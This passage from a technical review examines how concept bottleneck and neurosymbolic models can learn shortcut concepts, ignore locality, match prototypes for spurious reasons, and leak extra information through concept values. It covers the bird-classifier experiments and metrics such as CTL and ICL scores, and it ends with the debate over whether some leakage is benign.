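Every answer is right even though every concept is wrong, so testing on this task would never reveal the problem. It would appear only if someone reused the encoder for another task, such as adding the digits, where 0 + 0 would come out as 2.

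Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut: the encoder fits the training answers as well as any encoder could, but its concepts differ from the true ones. They study neurosymbolic networks, in which the head applies a logical rule that people wrote in advance. They also show how to count the shortcuts. Let g be a true combination of concepts, f the head's rule, and α a map that sends each true combination to the one the encoder reports. The number of maps that fit is

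Σ_α 1[ f(α(g)) = f(g) for every g in the training data ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. In the XOR example there are four true combinations, and the encoder can report either of two combinations for each without changing the answer. So 2⁴ = 16 maps fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

The number of digit readers that fit depends on the architecture and the task. If the network has to use the same reader for both images, only four are possible: correct, flipped, always 0 and always 1. The first two fit the XOR task. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, contrast this with a network that has to give the sum of the two digits. Only the correct reader fits that task, because the flipped one gets 0 + 0 wrong.

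Shortcuts also occur in trained networks, even when the training data contain every possible combination. Marconato and colleagues tested three kinds of neurosymbolic network on three-bit XOR and on adding handwritten digits. For each, they collected 30 models that had learned the task almost perfectly. Every XOR model had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of the addition models. When they forced each concept to depend only on its own part of the input, no model learned a shortcut on either task. One way to do this is to use the same reader for every part of the input. A reader that swaps 0 and 1 would still be a shortcut for two-bit XOR, but with three bits it gives the wrong answer, because flipping an odd number of bits changes the result.

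In their driving example, a car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light, so an encoder that classifies pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop whenever it should. If engineers reuse that encoder in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into pedestrians.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rule. A rule may give the same result when two concepts swap places, as "pedestrian or red light" does. In modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, the result may also stay the same when every value shifts by the same amount. The XOR flip is a small example of this, since it adds 1 to each digit and counts 2 as 0.

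If the data cannot distinguish between several meanings, the concept layer could at least show that. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that a network should spread its probability evenly over all the concept values that fit. For the digits 0 and 1, that would mean giving "0, 1" and "1, 0" a 50% chance each. A layer that stores a separate probability for each concept cannot express this. If it gave each digit a 50% chance of being 1, it would also treat "0, 0" and "1, 1" as possible, and the network could no longer determine the XOR answer. Such networks therefore settle on one reading without evidence for it. The bird classifier's layer also stores a separate probability for each attribute.

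### How much concept labels help

The bird classifier has an advantage over these networks because its training includes concept labels. Marconato and colleagues show that if the training data contain every combination of concepts and annotators label every concept in each, only the correct map fits the data. In the unrestricted XOR example, labelling one of the four combinations cuts the number of maps that fit from 16 to 8, and labelling all four leaves one. With a shared digit reader, a single labelled digit rules out the flip.

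Partial labelling is less dependable. In one experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of network to add digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. They scored the concepts out of 100 with F1, which penalises both missed and false detections. Even with some concept labels, two kinds of network scored below 1 and the third scored 21.5. Adding a penalty that encouraged the networks to use all the digits raised the scores to 88.0, 98.6 and 41.5.

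They also tested one kind of network on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. Concept labels raised its concept F1 from 39.4 to 60.5, but the F1 for its driving decisions fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The drop was partly due to poor annotation. In many scenes where a left turn was possible, the annotators had marked the concepts needed to predict it as absent.

The head in these experiments was fixed, whereas the bird classifier learns its head from data. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning the head makes the problem much worse. In the paper's main task, a network predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the network learns it.

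They then trained a concept bottleneck on pairs in which both digits were odd, both were even, or the first was odd and the second even. They tested it on the remaining kind, with the even digit first. The scores are F1 for the final answer, here out of 1:

| Supervision beyond the final answer | Familiar kinds of pair | New kind of pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Head only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
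| All concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All concepts and head | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A network can solve the training task by recording each digit as 1 if odd and 0 if even, then subtracting the second from the first. The result is 1 for odd–even pairs, 0 for matching pairs, and −1 for even–odd pairs, a value that never occurred in training. Full concept labels prevent the encoder from learning this odd/even encoding, but the head can still learn a rule that works only for the combinations it was trained on, even when the concepts it receives are readable.

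Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts of this kind, every network that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts and the right rule, up to reordering and renaming. The proof assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the head cannot gain confidence by mixing concept values. On digit addition with a shared reader, which meets these conditions, a concept bottleneck trained without concept labels reached a concept F1 of 0.99. On the odd-or-even task, the same design scored 0.09 for concepts and 0.90 for answers.

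The bird classifier could learn the wrong concepts even though every training photograph has all 112 labels. The labels come from a majority vote within each species, so they cannot distinguish "the legs in this photograph are yellow" from "this species usually has yellow legs". An encoder could fit them perfectly by examining the legs, or by recognising the species from its plumage and supplying the usual leg colour. The concept is therefore not identifiable from this dataset, and only experiments on trained networks can show what the encoder uses.

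### Which pixels a concept depends on

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, investigated this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. They trained concept bottlenecks jointly and independently on the same bird dataset, then made maps for photographs in which both models had predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the legs. Three saliency methods gave the same result for leg colour.

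Saliency maps are unreliable. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that existing methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks, and later researchers cite 2018 work by Adebayo and others on how fragile the maps are. Margeloiu and colleagues also published only a handful of examples, with no measure of how often the maps missed the right part of the input. On their own, the maps give reason to suspect that a unit doesn't mean what its label says, but they don't establish it.

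In a second test, which did not need saliency maps, Margeloiu and colleagues trained models on 36,369 knee x-rays with only one concept in the layer at a time. With joint training, the error in predicting arthritis severity was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. A head that received the true value of the same concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained variable must therefore have leaked information about severity. Independent and sequential training gave errors much closer to those from the true values.

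Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed images to test whether concept encoders respect locality. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine the concept, such as the tail for tail colour. An encoder respects locality if changes outside this region don't affect the value it predicts for the concept.

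Raman and colleagues first tested encoders on artificial images containing one, two, four or eight shapes, each a square or a triangle. No shape gave any information about the others. Every encoder learned to identify the shapes perfectly. The researchers then searched for the changes outside a shape's region that would move its concept value most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was at least 0.4 for every encoder and over 0.9 for those with seven layers. Depth seemed to affect the shift more than the number of parameters did.

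This was a worst-case search that could produce images unlike any a user would encounter. The same study also reports results for blacking out one shape at a time. Hiding the relevant shape moved its concept value by 0.500 on average, compared with only 0.052 for hiding a different shape. According to a caption, the study omitted this test for the artificial images, so these figures need some caution. If they are right, the seven-layer encoder mostly used the correct region in ordinary conditions, even though an adversary could mislead it by changing other parts of the image.

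Results on photographs were worse. For the bird dataset, Raman and colleagues blacked out the area around one body part and measured the average change in the concept values. They did the same for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Dataset and model | Relevant part hidden | Irrelevant part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
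| Birds, label-free version | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds, concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO, concept bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |

For birds, the choice of which part to hide made almost no difference to the predicted attributes. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after the tail was masked. Small average changes could be misleading, since most attributes are absent from any one bird and their predicted values can't fall much. Raman and colleagues partly addressed this by looking separately at tail colours and shapes that the network had predicted with at least 75% confidence. Even large masks over the tail barely changed those predictions. Results were similar when the masks were filled with average colours instead of black.

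### Attempts to enforce locality

Raman and colleagues could not bring the worst-case shift below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy, whether they stopped training early, penalised large weights or trained on deliberately altered images. Adding a side channel did not help either. They are more hopeful about newer designs, such as concept embedding models, which lowered the worst-case shift on the artificial images from 1.0 to 0.72, and a version that represents each concept as a probability distribution, which lowered it to 0.64.

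The masking results are less encouraging. In the table above, the concept embedding model responds less to masking an irrelevant part, but it also responds less to masking the relevant one. If masking the tail barely changes an encoder's estimate of tail colour, the encoder is not basing that estimate on the tail. The probabilistic version did somewhat better on COCO, with 0.024 for masking the relevant object and 0.008 for masking others, but on birds the corresponding figures were 0.008 and 0.007.

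More varied training data helped. Raman and colleagues compared images with the same true value for a concept and recorded the largest difference in the predicted value. This difference shrank as they trained on more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it fell to 0.06 for the artificial images and 0.14 for both sets of photographs. This fits the theory, because an encoder can substitute one concept for another only if the two usually occur together.

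Designers can also enforce locality through the architecture, but locality does not guarantee that a unit has the right meaning. In all their experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues cut each image into separate objects and passed each object through the encoder alone, so that no concept could depend on a neighbouring object. The networks still learned shortcuts on the odd-or-even task. Each concept depended only on the correct digit but often had the wrong value.

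### Prototypes that match for the wrong reasons

This problem may also affect the prototype network ProtoPNet, even though a person can see whether it matched one bird's head to another's. The match explains the decision only if patches that the network treats as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both directions on the bird dataset in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*.

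In the first test, they chose a prototype that the network had matched to a sensible place, such as the head, and altered the image so that the network would match the prototype somewhere else, such as the stomach. They changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five strongest prototypes for each, and counted a success if any of the five moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one version of ProtoPNet and 93.0% with another. Training on altered images cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but the networks' accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 percentage points.

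The second test is closer to what might happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and applied heavy JPEG compression to their photographs, which leaves traces that people barely notice. A network trained on the mixture was 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original test photographs, which had no added compression. If it still recognised about 80% of the birds from species whose training photographs were not compressed, it must have recognised only about 10% to 20% of the birds from the other species.

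The network had evidently learned to use the compression traces, but a user looking at the displayed prototypes would have seen only one bird's head matched to another with a high similarity score. The user would have had no reason to suspect that the score depended on the file format. Premise 4 describes this kind of hidden encoder fault. Something similar could happen in medicine if most images of a disease came from one hospital's scanner.

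Compressing a random half of the training images largely solved the accuracy problem, with scores of 75% to 78% on both kinds of photograph. But this fix depends on someone first suspecting that compression is the cause. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution with prototype networks, though they do not reject them. They urge particular care in fields such as medical imaging, where people are less likely to notice that a match makes no sense.

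### Whether correlated evidence is a fault

Defenders of concept layers can reply that inferring one feature from another is often reasonable. A birdwatcher who sees only the front half of a crow can be confident that its tail is black. Some photographs in the bird dataset don't show the tail, and Raman and colleagues suggest this is one reason the encoder learned to infer tail colour from other parts.

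They also show how accurate such inferences can be. Suppose that tail colour is strongly linked to s other traits. Each trait is present in at least a fraction β of birds and, when present, predicts the tail colour with an error rate of at most α. They derive a bound for a predictor that never uses the tail:

error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten traits, each present in 30% of birds and each wrong 2% of the time, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 5%. The second term is the chance that a bird has none of the ten traits, assuming the traits vary independently. An encoder like this could pass a validation study without responding to the tail at all.

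Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants from the layer. An inferred tail colour may be as good as an observed one for someone who needs only the species. It is less useful as an explanation, because the variable now means "the tail colour expected of a bird like this". It will be wrong when the tail is unusual, and that may be when someone checks it.

Inference can also make the breakdown of the head's score misleading. In the invented crow example, the black bill contributed 0.4 to the score. If the encoder inferred the black bill from the black wings, that 0.4 also comes from the wings, and one piece of evidence appears as two.

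Another reply is that better labels would solve most of these problems. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. Label-free concept bottlenecks get their labels from vision-language models, and Debole and colleagues point out that these labels are often unreliable. In their method, experts label a few images, and a statistical model extends those labels to images that the vision-language model represents similarly. Across four datasets, the method predicted concepts more accurately than methods that relied on automatic labels alone, even when experts had labelled as little as 1% of the images.

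Debole and colleagues treat accuracy as a precondition for interpreting a concept, but it isn't sufficient, because the encoder that infers tail colour from the rest of the bird is also accurate. The theory suggests that some labels are much more useful than others. The most useful images would be those in which features that usually occur together don't, such as a photograph of a bird with an unusual tail. Annotators would also have to label what each photograph shows rather than what is typical of the species.

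### When the list of concepts does not fit

Even if each variable matches its label, the layer could still mislead if it omits a concept that affects how the others relate. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to rise as the other falls, but someone who descends below the surface of a round Earth gets closer to both poles at once. Both measurements are correct, but the traveller can't reconcile them without a third concept, depth.

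Parisini and colleagues propose a way to detect such gaps. They train a concept bottleneck on the internal activations of a large model, which gives a direction in those activations for each named concept. They also train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many unlabelled features. For two named concepts r and l and an unlabelled feature j, they call the three frustrated if

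sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj × S_lj)

Here Z_rl is the similarity between the two named concepts, and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the feature. In the traveller's case, the two distances oppose each other, so Z_rl is negative. Both distances shrink as depth increases, so S_rj and S_lj are negative and their product is positive. Z_rl and this product have opposite signs, which suggests that something is missing from the list.

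The similarities give more weight to directions that affect the prediction, so features irrelevant to the task have little effect. Parisini and colleagues simulated a search for buried treasure 50 times on a flat Earth and 50 times on a round one. The weighted score was significantly higher for the round Earth (p = 0.0054), but the unweighted score did not differ clearly between the two (p = 0.118). The researchers also report frustration in real language and vision tasks. In those tasks, adding the missing concept changed how the network represented the others and brought its concepts closer to the human ones.

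Unlike checking each unit against its label, the method does not require anyone to guess in advance which concept is missing. However, a frustrated triplet is not strictly a contradiction, because three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another if the correlations are not too strong (down to −0.5 if all three are equal). A high score is therefore a reason to look for a missing concept but does not prove there is one, and a person still has to work out what the unlabelled feature represents.

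## Information the concept labels do not mention

When a list of concepts leaves out useful information, training can put that information into the values of the listed concepts. The values then carry information beyond their labels, which is called leakage. For example, the label for "black wings" is either 0 or 1, but the encoder can output any number in between, and the head can use the exact number.

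### How 0.91 and 0.99 can mean different birds

Suppose that crows and ravens have the same 112 attribute labels, including black wings. A head that received only the labels would have to guess between the two species. Now suppose that the encoder outputs 0.91 for black wings when the photograph shows a crow and 0.99 when it shows a raven. Both values round to "present", so the encoder's concept accuracy is perfect. But the head can multiply the value by 100 and subtract 95 to get a score for "raven":

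- crow: 100 × 0.91 − 95 = −4
- raven: 100 × 0.99 − 95 = +4

The usual conversion to probabilities turns these scores into a 2% and a 98% chance of a raven. The model's explanation would be that the bird is a raven because it has black wings, although crows have them too.

This behaviour lowers the total loss in joint training. The concept loss for a crow is −log 0.91, or about 0.094, compared with 0.010 for an output of 0.99. With the weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss, the difference would add less than 0.001 to the total loss, but the task loss falls from 0.69, its value for a coin toss, to 0.02.

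*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) states the problem more generally. Training requires each unit to predict its concept but does not prevent it from encoding other information. In the worst case, one unit could encode the whole input and still meet the requirement.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The model may then learn to store signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would unknowingly also change the model's information about spread.

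A more extreme encoder would identify the species first and then output whichever concept values make the head predict that species. The bird dataset makes this easy because each species has a single list of attributes. An encoder that recognised a crow could output the crow list, and the head would then predict "crow". The black wings would look like the reason for the answer, but the encoder would have output "black wings" because it had already identified a crow.

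Trained networks may partly work this way. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested six concept bottlenecks in *CBM-Bench*, using synthetic bird images in which one attribute replaces another. The networks detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance, although five of the six had a concept accuracy of 95% or 96% on ordinary photographs. Alshami and colleagues take this as a sign that the models memorise a list of attributes for each species. Synthetic images may also confuse a network for other reasons, so the result is only suggestive.

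### What rounding removes

Designers can round every concept value to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. This removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.99, so the head in the example would again do no better than chance. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports this effect on artificial data whose concepts are unrelated to the answer. A network with unrounded ("soft") values still reached high accuracy, but with rounded ("hard") values its accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level of chance.

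Rounding does not prevent an encoder from identifying the species first, since its outputs may already be zeros and ones. An encoder could also use wrong concept values to signal the species. Eight yes-or-no values have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code. If an encoder used 8 of the 112 attributes this way, about half of the eight values would be right by chance, and concept accuracy would fall by only about four percentage points.

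Training the encoder without the task loss no longer rewards such a code. Parisini and colleagues therefore call a model "hard" only if its values are rounded and it is trained independently, and they hold that such models by definition cannot leak. Without rounding, however, a model can leak even if the task is kept out of the encoder's training.

### Useful predictions from useless concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image and the labels gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. They used sequential training, in which the concept predictor is trained first and the head then learns to classify digits from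 the predicted concept probabilities. The head was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a head limited to the true labels.

A classifier for 4s gives a slightly higher probability to digits that look a little like a 4. Its output reflects how far an image is from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it contains some information about the image's shape. The "is a 4" values had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. This information leaked into the values even though the encoder's training never involved predicting odd or even.

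In another of their examples, the encoder changed its input only slightly. Each data point had two features and belonged to one of three concepts, and the boundary between the two possible answers cut across the concepts. True concept labels predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. The encoder identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time, yet a head trained on its unrounded outputs predicted the answer with 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% of a network trained on the original features. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the encoder's outputs, the points were arranged much as in the original data, so the head was mostly classifying a slightly transformed version of that data.

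The digit experiment rules out sequential training as a remedy. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested two others.

In one experiment, adding an unlabelled unit to carry the missing information did not keep that information out of the named units. The researchers generated three independent numbers, x, y and z, and trained a network to predict whether at least two were positive. The network had concepts for the signs of x and y only. Those two signs allow at most 75% accuracy, because half the time they differ and the answer depends on z. A jointly trained bottleneck with two units was more than 90% accurate, and each unit predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers added a third, unlabelled unit, its AUC for z was 0.4 and varied widely between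 runs, while the two named units still predicted z with an AUC of almost 0.7.

Researchers tested concept whitening on the task of deciding whether a digit was below 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and gave "is a 3" no axis. They could still predict any of the three concepts from any axis. One reason is that whitening makes the axes uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. Another reason is that the usual checks reduce each axis to one number per image, while later layers receive many.

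They also tried concepts with no meaning at all. They multiplied each pixel by a random number, added up the results, and labelled the concept "true" if the total fell below a random threshold. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time using images of 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Random concepts | Accuracy with values of 0 or 1 | Accuracy with unrounded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
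| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that received the pixels directly was 99% accurate. Mahinpei and colleagues warned, based on the middle column, that leakage may be a problem even for rounded concepts. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the definition, because the random labels here contain information about the answer. Either way, high accuracy with rounded values does not show that the concepts mean anything.

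Mahinpei and colleagues see a use for unrounded values. If these values predict the answer much better than rounded ones, the concept list probably fits the task poorly, and experts may be able to improve it.

### Measuring the excess

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the information in a predicted concept with the information in its true label. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

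CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here I is mutual information, as before, and H(y) is the entropy of the answer, which measures how uncertain the answer is without the input. If crows and ravens are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The true label for black wings gives 0 bits about which bird it is, while the values 0.91 and 0.99 give 1 bit, so the score is 1, the maximum. A negative difference means the encoder learned the concept poorly, and the formula counts it as zero.

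The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison for a pair of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The score is positive if, for example, the predicted values for wing colour and tail colour reveal more about each other than the true labels do. Averaging the score over all concepts or pairs of concepts gives one figure for the whole model.

Parisini and colleagues checked the leakage scores against another measure of leakage. They replaced all of a network's concept values with the true ones and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a head trained on true values. A head that relies on leaked information does badly in this test because replacing the values removes that information. Two networks trained on images of three-dimensional shapes both had perfect concept accuracy and perfect task accuracy, but in the test one lost no accuracy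 and the other lost 67 percentage points. Both leakage scores reflected this difference, which the ordinary accuracy figures did not show.

Across eight datasets, six of them artificial, the correlation between the CTL score and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was 0.72 on the bird dataset and lowest on photographs of skin lesions, where the score explained about a quarter of the variation. The ICL score usually had a weaker correlation with the loss.

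Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage, but never to zero. Logits leaked more than probabilities, since they give the encoder more room for extra information. Leakage also rose in seven of nine comparisons when a linear head had to learn a nonlinear relationship. This last result is awkward for concept bottlenecks, because designers choose linear heads so that people can read them. If the real relationship is nonlinear, training can move the nonlinear part into the encoder.

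The vectors in concept embedding models let the encoder pass on even more information that the concept labels do not mention. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier results in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged. They conclude that these models may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

Alshami and colleagues provide perhaps the clearest case of large-scale leakage. One of their datasets has 158 classes of object but only 40 concepts, which describe parts that many classes share. A classifier that received the true concept labels was about 12% accurate:

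| Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three hard bottlenecks | 98% | 9–10% |
| Three soft bottlenecks | 98–99% | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network | – | 77% |

A user of a soft bottleneck would see an almost entirely correct list of parts, but whether those parts were actually present could account for only about 12 of the 71 to 75 percentage points.

One of the soft models was the minimal concept bottleneck, which Almudévar and colleagues designed to prevent leakage. It adds a penalty that pulls each unit towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when the concept is absent, so values such as 0.91 and 0.99 would move closer together. The model was still 72% accurate in this test, so at the strength used the penalty cannot have removed most of the leaked information.

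### What the scores can miss

If one of 112 concepts had the maximum CTL score and the others had zero, the average would be only 0.009, which would hide a serious leak. Scores for individual concepts would show that leak, but they can miss information carried by several concepts together. In an XOR task, the two digits together determine the answer, though neither reveals it alone. An encoder could similarly encode the species in small changes to several concept values while both scores remained at zero. A linear head could not decode an XOR pattern, but a deeper one could. Parisini and colleagues consider such higher-order effects generally less important than the ones they measure.

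The scores can also look good because a model does not use its concepts to make predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL and ICL scores of 0.0523 and 0.0124 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.0017 and 0.0000 for an energy-based design. The energy-based model has lower (better) scores because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept values therefore do not explain its predictions, even though they contain little extra information.

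The encoder that identifies the species first could also score zero. If it recognises a crow from the scenery and outputs exactly the concept labels for a crow, its outputs contain no excess information. The scores only compare outputs with labels, so they cannot show how the encoder produced those outputs.

### Nonsense words as concepts

Another way to find leakage is to replace the concepts with irrelevant ones and see whether accuracy falls. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) did this with a common type of label-free bottleneck. The bottleneck was more than 85% accurate on a 100-class image task with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as its concepts. Words from an encyclopedia article on Roman law worked equally well.

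They call the cause the linearity problem. In these models, a pretrained network turns the image into a list of numbers e. A matrix W_c turns e into concept values, and the head multiplies those values by another matrix, W_f. The output is therefore

W_f(W_c e) = (W_f W_c)e = We

where W is a single matrix. The two steps amount to one linear classifier that acts directly on e. For example, suppose that e consists of two numbers, a and b, and that the two concept values are a + b and a − b. The head can recover a as half their sum and b as half their difference, and can then use them as it likes. It makes no difference whether the designers call the concepts "wing" and "beak" or "jurisprudentes" and "handle".

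This works only if there are enough concepts to preserve the useful information in e. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using e, random concepts will very probably keep them separable once the number of concepts is on the order of the length of e. The paper proposes splitting the decision into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts, so that it would take far more random concepts to have the same effect.

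Tapli and colleagues instead add a non-linear step to the encoder, so that the matrices no longer combine into one. With this step, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points, from about 85% to about 60%, on a task where guessing would give 1%. The choice of concepts now matters, but a good deal of information still passes through the random strings, so their claim that the step makes predictions genuinely depend on the concepts seems too strong. The bird classifier's encoder is also non-linear, as were the encoders that leaked in the digit experiments. Tapli and colleagues say that their final models need further checks for leakage.

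They also propose a way to screen concepts before training. A vision-language model scores how well each concept matches an image, and the screening measures the entropy of the 100 highest scores. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out, and the maximum is log 100, or about 4.61. On the 100-class task, entropy averaged 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. For the birds, the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for the human-annotated attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The smaller gap may be due more to how well the vision-language model handles fine details of birds than to the attributes themselves. The test checks whether concepts suit the images, but not whether the trained head will use them as intended.

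*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter control. It shuffles the real concept labels between images, then retrains the model. Each label is as common as before and occurs with the same other labels, but no longer contains information about the image or the answer. If the model still predicts the answer well, the information must have leaked. In these tests, the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, whereas a label-free bottleneck leaked strongly.

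*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces only some of the concepts with random ones and measures how much a model gains from receiving true concept values. If the true values make the model less accurate, the paper treats this as a possible sign of leakage.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Most concept lists are incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can predict every concept that a future task will need. When a list lacks necessary information, the network has to get it some other way or perform badly. The paper assumes that a large loss of accuracy is usually unacceptable, even in exchange for a more interpretable model, and cites user studies in support.

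Barbiero and colleagues accept that leakage about the answer can be useful if designers control it. But they consider leakage between concepts always undesirable, because it makes the model's concepts match human concepts less closely.

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes two conditions under which leakage is benign. Suppose the representation of concept i has a named part, C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a residual part, Rᵢ, which it does not. Let R be all the residual parts together, and let Ĉ₋ᵢ and C₋ᵢ be the representations and true values of the other concepts.

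- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual parts contain everything that the input reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The named part adds as much information about the answer, given the rest of the layer, as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In the crow example, leakage would be benign if the black-wings unit contained only 0 or 1 and a separate unit contained whatever distinguishes a crow from a raven. Someone could then correct the black-wings value without erasing that distinction. Localization would fail if the separate unit also contained the wing colour, because the black-wings unit would then add no information.

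To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term: the task loss that the network would have if all its named concepts had their true values. The lowest possible value of this loss is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by increasing the information in the residual parts. The proof assumes that interventions affect only the named parts and that the head is flexible enough to fit the data.

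Localization has no similar proof. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If training supplies the true wing colour in a particular unit, the head can use that unit, which is simpler than having the encoder compute the colour again elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga found some support for this by training an ordinary network without a concept loss but with the new loss term, which sets 22 of the network's units to the true concept values. Those units learned to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 80.79%.

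The two conditions describe only the layer, so the head might still make no use of the named units. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore considers benign leakage necessary but not sufficient for a model with an incomplete concept list to be accurate and respond well to corrections.

The main experiment uses a version of the bird dataset with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model is a hybrid with 22 concept units, 500 free units and a linear head, trained with the new loss term. The other is an independently trained bottleneck with only the 22 concepts.

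| Measure | Hybrid with 500 free units | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each head used for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models. This is close to the 4.45 for two independent bottlenecks trained with different random seeds, and far above the 0.05 expected from choosing five of the hybrid's 522 units at random. Without the new loss term, the hybrid's overlap with the independent bottleneck was 2.01.

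Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the hybrid should not count as interpretable if the independent bottleneck does. On this view, the claim that leakage makes a model less interpretable is unfalsifiable unless critics specify a measure that would show it. Espinosa Zarlenga also considers a partial explanation useful, and sees little reason to prefer a much less accurate model that can explain no more.

Espinosa Zarlenga adds that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. This seems to confuse explaining a prediction with fully describing the bird. The independent bottleneck's description of the bird is incomplete, but its score depends only on the 22 concept values, so those values fully account for what the head did. In the hybrid, they do not.

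### Whether these measures could detect a hidden reason

None of the three measures is well suited to finding a hidden reason. The difference in task accuracy, about 26 percentage points or roughly a third of the hybrid's correct answers, shows that the free units matter but not what information they contain. They might record the shape of the bill, which an expert would accept as a reason, or the scenery behind the bird.

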